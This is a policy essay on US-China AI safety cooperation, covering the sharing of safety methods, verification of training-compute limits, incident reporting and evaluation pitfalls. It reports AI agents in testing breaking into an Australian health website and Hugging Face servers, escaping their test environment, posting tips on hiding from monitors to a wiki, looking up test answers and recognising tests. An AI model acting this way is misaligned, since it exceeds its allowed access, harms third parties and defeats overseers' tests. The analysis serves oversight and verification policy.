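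Inspect, the British testing software that the Shanghai AI Laboratory used, is a better model for cooperation between rivals. The British institute published the code, so the laboratory could use it without a joint project. The software runs a test and records the results, but testers can keep their own questions private. Since the code is public, Chinese users can check it for backdoors before they run it. Britain gave up very little and got more comparable results.

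The US Commerce Department took a blunter approach when it put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List. AI Frontiers notes that the US government generally justifies such listings by an organisation's ties to a foreign military. That may be a sensible way to keep technology from the army, but the listing depends on who the partner is, not on what the two sides discuss. An American might now avoid talking to the academy about stop orders, which would give away almost nothing, yet work with an unlisted Chinese laboratory on more efficient training.

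### Talking without transferring technology

A RAND commentary published in January 2025 recommends that American and Chinese experts meet but mostly avoid technical matters. They could discuss how to manage risks, which capabilities should count as red lines, what a developer should do when a model crosses one, and how to run a safety institute. The United States might even learn more than it taught, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, with which American officials had little experience.

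Part of the aim is to know the right people before an emergency. RAND notes that the United States could share nuclear locks with the Soviet Union partly because their experts had met for years, and that the lack of such contact hindered similar help to China and Pakistan. The proposal is a sensible minimum. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected in November 2026 could stay within that minimum if officials compared procedures and thresholds, but would go beyond it if they compared prompts.

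Its weakness is that some dangers need a technical remedy. Colleagues in Beijing may learn that a model should obey stop orders but not know how to train one that does. If an American laboratory knows how and doesn't tell them, Americans also bear part of the risk, since they share the internet with Chinese AI agents and anyone can download many Chinese models. In one small example, the old jailbreak still worked on Alibaba's model long after OpenAI had blocked it. A warning with a general account of the defence might have closed the gap sooner if Alibaba lacked the knowledge, but it may simply have had other priorities.

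RAND argues that a lead of a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up, even if China's researchers would find most of the same techniques anyway. The leading American models are about seven months ahead of the leading Chinese ones, so a method that saved Chinese developers one month would shorten that lead by about a seventh.

If Chinese researchers would need six months to find a safety method themselves, sharing it today gives up six months of advantage but also gains six months of protection. If they would need twelve, both figures double. The decision to share therefore depends on whether a month of protection is worth more than a month of advantage, not just on whether China would eventually find the method anyway.

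Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to look for anything that makes their models more useful, so they will probably find a safety method that also makes models much more capable fairly soon, even if the Americans withhold it. They have less reason to look for a method that only makes models safer, and might go without it for years. Withholding that kind of method gains the Americans very little and could leave a danger in place.

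The best methods to share may be those that make a model less capable in one dangerous respect, such as filtering material on pathogens out of its training data. A developer that does this well gets a model that knows less about biological weapons and is no better at anything else. Filtering also suits open-weight models, because users can remove a model's refusals more easily than they can add knowledge it never had. The Americans would have to describe the filter in general terms, though, because a terrorist could use a detailed list of what to remove to decide what to read.

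## Checking a claim instead of trusting it

In the earlier example, a country should hold back a new AI system only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its partner will too, because it gets 0 if it holds back while the partner races. Suppose the country now has inspectors with a 90% chance of catching a racing partner early enough for it to start racing too and get 2. Holding back while the partner races then yields 1.8 on average, so the country should hold back if the chance that its partner will too is greater than one in six.

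If inspectors find a forbidden training run, they have shown that a partner broke its promise, whether its government lied, changed its mind or couldn't control a company. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so other governments had to guess what the Soviet Union was doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether an AI agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it.

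Verification replaces trust only for the specific claim that inspectors check. One closely studied claim is that nobody has carried out a training run above an agreed size, measured in operations (the individual multiplications and additions that chips perform). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking AI agreements. Four of them limit the size of a single training run, with ceilings from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The example below uses 10^26.

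### How long a forbidden run takes

An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 40% of its rated speed. A data centre with 10,000 of them would do 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^26 after 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

Nvidia's newer B200 is rated at a little over twice the speed of the H100. At the same efficiency, it does about 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take about 129 days.

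| Number of chips | Time to reach 10^26 with the older chip | With the newer chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 129 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 13 days |

Inspectors who came once a year could miss an entire training run. If the ceiling were 10^24 operations, even 10,000 of the older chips would exceed it in three days. The agreement would also have to define an operation, because chips work faster when they use less precise numbers.

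### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the American and Chinese governments could check each other's compliance. In the simplest version of the plan, each government declares every data centre that houses AI chips and keeps an up-to-date registry of the chips. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and look for a random sample of those in the registry. They may also install cameras to stop anyone moving chips to a secret site between visits.

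The count needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up the registry and the counts in under a year if they had the political will. New chips would be easier to track than the millions already in use, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

Suppose 5 of 100 declared sites are cheating and the inspectors visit 10 at random. The first site they visit has a 95/100 chance of being honest, the second has a 94/99 chance if the first was honest, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 58% chance that all ten are honest, so the inspectors have a 42% chance of visiting at least one cheating site. They would have to visit 45 sites to raise that to 95%. In the restraint example, a 42% chance of detection lowers the confidence a country needs in its partner only from 67% to 54%.

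Repeated visits help more. If the inspectors visited a new random sample of ten sites every month, they would complete nine rounds during a 290-day run and have a 99% chance of visiting a cheating site. With the newer chips, the run would end after four rounds, and the chance would be 88%.

A government that did the whole training run at one site would be harder to catch. Nine rounds of inspection would include that site only 61% of the time, and four rounds only 34%. Inspectors should therefore visit the largest sites most often instead of giving every site an equal chance.

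These figures all assume that a visit reveals the cheating and that the cheating site is on the list of declared sites. Inspectors who choose from that list will never visit an undeclared site, however many visits they make.

### Recording what the chips do

Counting the chips at a site does not show what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator of a data centre records the work its chips do and then shows that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run. A run of 10^26 operations would keep one H100 busy for about 69 million hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 88 million chip-hours in a year, so if the operator could prove how it used a quarter of those hours, too few would remain for such a run.

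The task is much harder for a whole country. A country with a million such chips would have to account for more than 99% of their time. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million frontier AI chips to China, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several distant data centres, so small amounts of unexplained chip time at many sites could add up to a forbidden training run.

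The records have to be hard to fake. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that sits on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. For each batch of data, it calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they pick some at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where software checks it without showing it to the inspectors. Optical splitters copy the light signals in the cables, so each side can check the other's equipment without trusting it.

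Random checks work far better on records than on buildings. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks will find at least one false record with 96% probability, however many records there are. But the device monitors only what enters and leaves the data centre. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out, though the work itself could continue inside. It also depends on guards and inspectors to make sure there is no other connection.

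Scher and Thiergart suggest another method that doesn't require inspectors to see any code. The operator would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group could still answer customers' questions in text, but it could not exchange data with the others fast enough to train a large model efficiently. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and watch them with cameras. But the slow connections might also rule out legitimate work with images and video.

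### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors can also check a training record by repeating part of the training. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data used between them. The inspectors choose an interval at random, start from the copy saved at its beginning, and repeat the training in a data centre that both sides trust. If the result matches the next saved copy, that part of the record is probably true.

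Inspectors who repeat the training might get a slightly different copy of the model even if the operator is honest, because large clusters don't always add numbers in the same order and small rounding errors build up. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training, says exact repetition is difficult in software built for speed, so it allows for small differences. A dishonest operator could try to hide cheating within that allowance. Exact repetition may be getting easier, at least for running finished models. Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek has published software that makes its calculations repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. A Chinese company may therefore already have supplied one of the parts that an inspection system needs.

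The method in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional repetition. It added little work for the developer in tests on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, which are far smaller than frontier models.

*SciCheck* (2026) describes a similar method for scientists. One scientist posts a full plan for a training run, and a second later checks the run by repeating random segments of it. The first scientist doesn't have to record experiments done before posting the plan. That is sensible for research, where readers only want to know whether a published result is real, but under a treaty the unrecorded experiments might be the violation. A treaty therefore needs both repeated samples and an account of all the chips' time.

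### Looking for undeclared sites

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have governments search for hidden chips using sales records, satellite images, and data on heat and electricity use. Its drafters expect that even secret government programmes will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

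Epoch AI has used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest but would still miss about a million.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four.

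Those results apply to sites that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Such a site could break the limit in 29 to 290 days with the older chips. They relied on a single public study for the satellite threshold, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

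Scher and Thiergart have more confidence in tracking chips from the factory than in finding secret buildings. But tracking does little about chips that disappeared before the agreement, and governments would depend heavily on spies and whistleblowers to find those. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are.

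### What exists and what is still on paper

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with an agreement. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others use people: whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but that a determined state could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Their paper is a working draft without formal peer review.

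| Method | Progress by late 2026 | Authors' estimate of the time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry, site visits and chip counts | Relies on existing methods | Under 1 year |
| Satellite searches | In use, but weak against small or hidden sites | Under 1 year |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | A design, with a pilot of a related system under way | A few months for a demonstration device |
| Repeating samples of training | Tested on small language models | None given for frontier models |
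| Chips that report their own location | Existing chips are probably too easy to tamper with | 2 to 4 years |
| A secure processor beside each AI chip | Still needs research and development | 2 to 3 years, including fitting |
| Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Too costly for routine large-scale training | None given |
| Cryptographic keys that let several countries jointly approve a training run | No prototype | None given |

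The estimates in years come from Scher and Thiergart, who made them in November 2024 and assumed strong political support, which has not arrived. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still rated the secure processor as needing research and development, so the two to three years have probably not really begun.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is running the network pilot, which combines network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Both descriptions come from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, and the firm has an interest in making the field sound promising. Checking one rack is also much easier than checking a data centre with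 100,000 chips that a hostile government controls.

### Building the measurement together

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons. American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough to enforce the limit, and the treaty went unratified for years. In August and September 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each country set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while the other's scientists measured it. The two governments then negotiated new rules for measurement, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Bucknall and colleagues say the experiment helped arms control agreements progress.

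The two countries tried out the measurement before either had to rely on it. An error in 1988 would have been embarrassing, but it would not have left one country defenceless or led to a false accusation. The scientists also learned how much access they needed, so the negotiators could rely less on guesses.

A limit on the size of an explosion is quite similar to a limit on the size of a training run, but instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, and a training run gives off no comparable signal. The Soviet Union was also roughly America's equal in nuclear weapons and had already signed the limit, whereas China is behind in AI and has signed nothing similar.

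American and Chinese engineers could jointly test ways to verify limits on AI. Each team could bring a small cluster of chips, an open-weight model and public data, then try to hide a forbidden run from the other team's instruments. Both teams would learn which checks fail without having to reveal secrets, and a public design would guard against hidden flaws. The experiment would not commit either government to a limit, so the engineers could begin even while both governments refuse to slow AI development.

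### Claims that are hard to check

Even a perfect count of operations may not measure what governments care about. Baker and colleagues point out that someone still has to show that staying below a technical limit makes a model safe.

Algorithmic progress lets developers build the same model with less computing. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. After three years, a developer that stays below the 10^26 limit can build what would once have taken 8 × 10^26, and a run that once needed 10,000 chips needs only 1,250, too few for satellites to find reliably. Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would have to agree on how fast methods were improving, which is difficult because laboratories keep their best methods secret.

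In distillation, a developer copies a stronger model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Kimmel lists China's distillation of American models among the complaints of Beijing's critics. Distillation may need far less computing power than the original training, so it could stay well under a limit on computing power. The stronger model's owner can look for suspicious customers in its records, but a careful copier can spread its questions over many accounts. Inspectors might find the answers in the copier's training data but be unable to prove where they came from.

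A company can finish a model legally and then set thousands of copies to work on its own research. This work may send little data outside the building, so monitoring outgoing traffic would reveal little about it. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that Chinese regulators can inspect a public service's training data and algorithms, but that no rule gives an outside evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. Dario Amodei has proposed such a role, with roughly the access of an employee. A resident evaluator could see how staff used a model, unless the laboratory did some of the work elsewhere.

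Intent is hard to verify. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government defend its hospitals or attack someone else's. The chips do the same work in both cases, and the records would look alike. Inspectors might find a written order or a list of targets, but those are ordinary intelligence, and the government can change its targets later. An AI agreement that banned training "for hostile purposes" would therefore be as hard to enforce as the 2015 promise on commercial hacking.

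For these claims, a government has to go back to due diligence and costly signals.

### Whether either country would let inspectors in

Kimmel expects China to resist openness while it is behind, and he is probably right in the case of a limit on training. American officials would learn from a full declaration how many chips China has, including any smuggled ones, and could use the information to tighten export controls. China does let international inspectors into some civil nuclear facilities, but it gives up little by doing so because it already has nuclear weapons.

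Inspection would also benefit China, because it could check the Americans, who have far more chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that openness could also get China more chips. If American officials could verify how a buyer used exported chips, they could replace some blanket bans with narrower rules. Washington moved in the opposite direction in November 2026, so Beijing has little reason to expect such an offer soon.

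Some Chinese scholars are at least willing to discuss verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper that Chinese and Western scholars published on 24 November, examines what verification between the two countries could and couldn't do. It argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation on risks that cross borders. These scholars don't speak for Beijing. China could join research on the tools without accepting a limit, and an American negotiator should expect no more than that for now.

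American companies might be just as reluctant. On 28 July 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. That weakens the claim that they oppose verification altogether, but asking for tools is much easier than letting a Chinese inspector near the servers that hold their best models. Companies would also want to know whether a monitoring device could shut down their chips. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which should reassure companies and governments that a rival could not turn off their computers on its own.

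Both countries also worry about exposing their secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal system as one that proves compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools could do this. The network device is a good example, because inspectors would never see the data itself.

The tools that would protect secrets best are mostly unfinished. Scher and Thiergart write that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so an agreement signed soon would need more inspectors inside buildings. They also compare the secrecy of AI code in some possible futures to that of nuclear weapon locations, and call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". The fear of exposing secrets is therefore a strong argument today against repeating samples of a company's real training runs,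 but a much weaker one against counting chips or checking the cables between them, because inspectors could do both without seeing any code.

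## Dangers that a working agreement can miss

Even if the United States and China kept every promise in an AI safety agreement and let inspectors confirm it, people could still be harmed. Governments can act only on what they know and make promises only for the people they control. Two accidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how much a well-meaning government might not know.

### The Medicare breach

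Early on 19 June 2026, eastern Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and failed. Then it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and took both public and non-public data.

The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. These details and most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament.

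| Date in Australia | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the site offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about it | 92 |
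| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Suppose the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Washington and Beijing had a warning line staffed around the clock, and American law required companies to report a breach on the day they discovered it. Washington still could not have warned Beijing before August, because OpenAI didn't know about the breach. If OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, the law and the line together would have brought the warning forward by 29 days, about a third of the delay. Without the law, the American official on the line might have had nothing to pass on until September. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that telling the victims was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

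A warning in August could have been limited to which page had the flaw and when the agent had used it. The operator could then have taken the site offline without learning anything about OpenAI's model, so at least some warnings would reveal little to a competitor. Until someone closed the site, a criminal who found the same flaw could have used it too.

A direct line would also have avoided some of the confusion in Australia. OpenAI emailed a public tip-off inbox, and nobody read the message for a day and a half. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it nine days after the email. A government with a good line to Beijing or Washington would still need to get each warning to the right people at home.

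Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He now thinks it is better to warn people with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Governments could design a channel that allows incomplete warnings and lets the sender correct them later without penalty.

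Faster reporting would not have shortened the first 54 days, the longest part of the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Kwon agreed the Australians might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed it. OpenAI found the breach only by searching billions of past training and test runs. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on these searches. Software that checked an agent's outgoing connections while the agent worked might have caught the intrusion within minutes.

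Australia plans to require AI companies to report such incidents, under a law it intends to introduce in 2027. The official review behind the plan recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). If a company's duty to report begins when it discovers an incident, it has a reason not to look hard for incidents. Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by also requiring companies to keep records of what their agents do and to search those records on a fixed schedule.

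### Accidents before release

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected covers advanced models "before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But a dangerous model can do harm before it reaches the public. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) explains that the Medicare breach happened during the company's internal training and evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face in July also happened at that stage.

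In that attack, agents escaped their test environment, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a tool the company used to monitor its security. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, so the problem isn't limited to one careless company.

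For several days nobody connected the attack with OpenAI. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether it was affected. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were to blame.

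If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have called Washington on 16 July to ask whether this was an American attack. An honest American official would have had to say he didn't know, and an official concealing an attack would have given the same answer. To give a better answer, each government would need a way to ask all its major laboratories, within hours, to search their records for a particular intrusion.

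The behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop. A channel for serious incidents would not have covered this, since nothing serious had happened yet. Laboratories could share such early signs at regular technical meetings instead.

A reporting rule can also miss a kind of incident that its drafters didn't foresee. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers found AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki, using its pages to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed its role. The European Union's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident doesn't fit neatly into either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.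 A reporting channel needs a category for strange events whose importance nobody can judge yet.

An agreement that led to more testing could even increase this danger, if more laboratories ran powerful agents with few safeguards in badly sealed test environments. American and Chinese experts could begin by comparing how they contain a test: whether the agent can reach the internet, who watches it, and what would make them stop the test. They could share these details without revealing much about how to build a better model.

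### Passing a shared test

American and Chinese testers could agree on an evaluation, run it honestly and still both reach the wrong conclusion. One reason is that models can sometimes recognise a test. In 2025, researchers showed leading models records of tests and of ordinary use, and found that the models could often tell them apart. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described this ability as increasingly common.

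Researchers know less about whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested, but the effect varied.

Even partial recognition can make a test misleading. In an invented example, a model disobeys one stop order in twenty in real use but always obeys when it recognises a test. If it never recognised a test, it would have about a one in five million chance of obeying all 300 orders in the test described earlier. If it recognised nine test orders in ten, it would disobey only one in 200 and would get a perfect score 22% of the time. If it recognised 99 in 100, it would get a perfect score 86% of the time. Once recognition is nearly complete, adding more test orders of the same kind would help very little.

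Agents can also get good results by cheating. OpenAI said that its models visited Australian government websites as they "attempted to look up answers". If a model finds the answers this way, testers learn little from a high score about whether it could work them out.

Sharing a single test makes these errors worse in one respect. Both countries may miss a fault that a second, different test might have caught, and each government will treat the other's confidence as support for its own. This is another reason to have each office write its own secret questions and compare only the results.

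A narrow assignment can also keep outside testers from examining the most useful evidence. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse the Hugging Face attack, but only the events from 7 to 13 July. They therefore had no mandate to examine the weeks in which the behaviour developed. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, the American senator Richard Blumenthal cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing and that its newest model was harder to audit (Blumenthal, 2026). The letter is an accusation and proves neither claim.

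Testers could make tests harder for a model to detect by copying tasks from real use and changing the tests often. They would still need to monitor the model after release, since real use is the only setting that cannot be mistaken for a test. A certificate that both governments recognise should record which failures the testers looked for and how often they looked, without calling the model safe.

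### Obedience to harmful orders

A model that always does what its operator wants will not escape or attack a hospital by accident. But its operator can still order it to find everyone who attended a protest, and making the model more reliable also makes it better at this.

Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Soldiers and police rarely refuse, but a leader has to consider that they might. If obedient machines could do their work, that restraint would disappear, in a democracy as much as in a one-party state. A small group inside a government or an AI company might then be able to take power with very little help.

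Some Chinese systems already serve political control. The China Media Project says its tests have repeatedly shown that Chinese models advance the Communist Party's political goals, including the suppression of sensitive speech. These tests are evidence about what chatbots will discuss, but they don't show that safety cooperation has strengthened the police or that any model could replace them.

Supporters of a narrow agreement can reply that it doesn't have to solve this problem. The nuclear locks of the 1960s were worth sharing even though they did nothing for the people Moscow ruled or threatened. Losing control of a Chinese AI agent would not protect dissidents or free anyone, and neither would refusing to discuss pathogens with Beijing.

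That reply is convincing as long as the joint work adds little to a government's power over people. Filtering dangerous biology out of training data adds almost nothing to that power, but a method for training models never to question an order might add a great deal.

A model can obey every order to stop and still refuse some orders to act, so the two governments could agree that models should obey stop orders without promoting obedience to orders to act. Limits on what an operator may order would have to come mostly from domestic law, such as a rule that several officials must approve certain uses and that a court can read the records. Such rules would protect people much less in China, where the party controls the courts.

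### People and companies outside the agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would bind the two governments and, if they passed the necessary laws, their companies, but not a criminal in a third country who had already downloaded an open-weight model. He would have no reason to report an accident, and neither government could recall his copy.

The test of Kimi K3 suggests that such a criminal could do real damage to poorly defended networks. The China Media Project notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has found open-weight models "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse".

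AI incidents can also harm countries outside the agreement. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents involving its agents, and it confirmed that agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites. A warning channel between Washington and Beijing would not have alerted the Australians. The United States and China could agree to pass relevant warnings on to other countries, though neither would want the other to announce its companies' failures without giving it a say first.

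Both governments could ask developers to test models before publishing their weights and to hold back the most dangerous models. Companies elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, might still release similar models, so the two governments would eventually need more partners. Stricter release rules would also deprive defenders of tools like the Chinese open-weight model that, Tom's Hardware reports, helped Hugging Face in July.

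Better defences work against both criminals and runaway agents, and need nobody's consent. Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. He was right that others could deliberately do what OpenAI's agents did by accident, though the advice was convenient for his company, whose agents had just broken into some of those websites. The Medicare agent used a flaw that Kwon called "not super-sophisticated", and an attacker with a much weaker model might have found it.

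### Approval without judgement

A human can approve every decision and still have very little control. If a system recommends 240 targets in an eight-hour shift, the officer in charge has two minutes for each. To refuse one, he needs some evidence that the system is wrong, but often all the evidence he has comes from the system itself.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for students without one. They also often followed the aid's wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. The participants were students rather than trained officers, but experiments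 with professional pilots have found the same kinds of error.

Automation bias has probably contributed to deaths in war. In March and April 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq and Kuwait shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. A Pentagon advisory panel found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. Automation bias was at most part of the cause, because other faults also contributed, including problems with the signals that identify friendly aircraft.

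People can trust machines too little as well as too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or a machine. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little more tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, not soldiers in combat, but the result suggests that training could help.

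The Lima statement doesn't prevent this, although the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes it as keeping AI "out of the command and control of nuclear weapons". A machine could still detect the supposed attack, estimate the time left and recommend a response, which the president would only have to approve.

Armies could test whether their officers are really in control by planting 100 wrong recommendations in an exercise and counting how many the officers reject. If they reject 30, human approval removes less than a third of the errors. The two countries could share this method while keeping their results secret. They could also set a minimum time for decisions that are not urgent, though a long wait would be impractical when a missile is approaching.

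### Whether agreements make governments relax

An agreement may also lead a government to do less at home. An American official could respond to demands for compulsory testing by saying that the dialogue with China is already dealing with the problem. A company could argue that a stricter law would go beyond what Beijing has accepted.

There is no good evidence yet that this has happened with AI. The two governments announced their channel only in September 2026, and Trump was already playing down calls for restraint before then, so the channel can't have caused his reluctance to regulate. The closest experiments concern climate policy. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a cheap measure that signed households up for green electricity by default. The drop disappeared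 when the researchers explained how little the cheap measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. A survey about electricity is weak evidence about governments and AI, but the mechanism is plausible.

The opposing argument is that talks force governments to improve their own oversight, because they can't use the channel properly otherwise. This assumes Triolo is right that the channel depends on domestic reporting rules. Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system. If this argument holds, even a modest dialogue gives officials who want stricter rules a deadline and a reason to request funding.

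There is little sign of this effect so far either, since neither government has publicly named an office to run the channel. Australia, which is not part of the channel, announced plans for mandatory reporting and a regulator within seven weeks of revealing the Medicare breach. A public failure may therefore do more to advance domestic rules than a dialogue does, though Australia is only one case and has not yet passed its law.

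The two governments could lower the risk of false reassurance by stating in the agreement that it sets only a minimum, and by publishing each year what they require of their own companies. They should also be frank about how little a warning line can do, because a minister who announces that the two countries have made AI safe will find it harder to ask for a testing law later.
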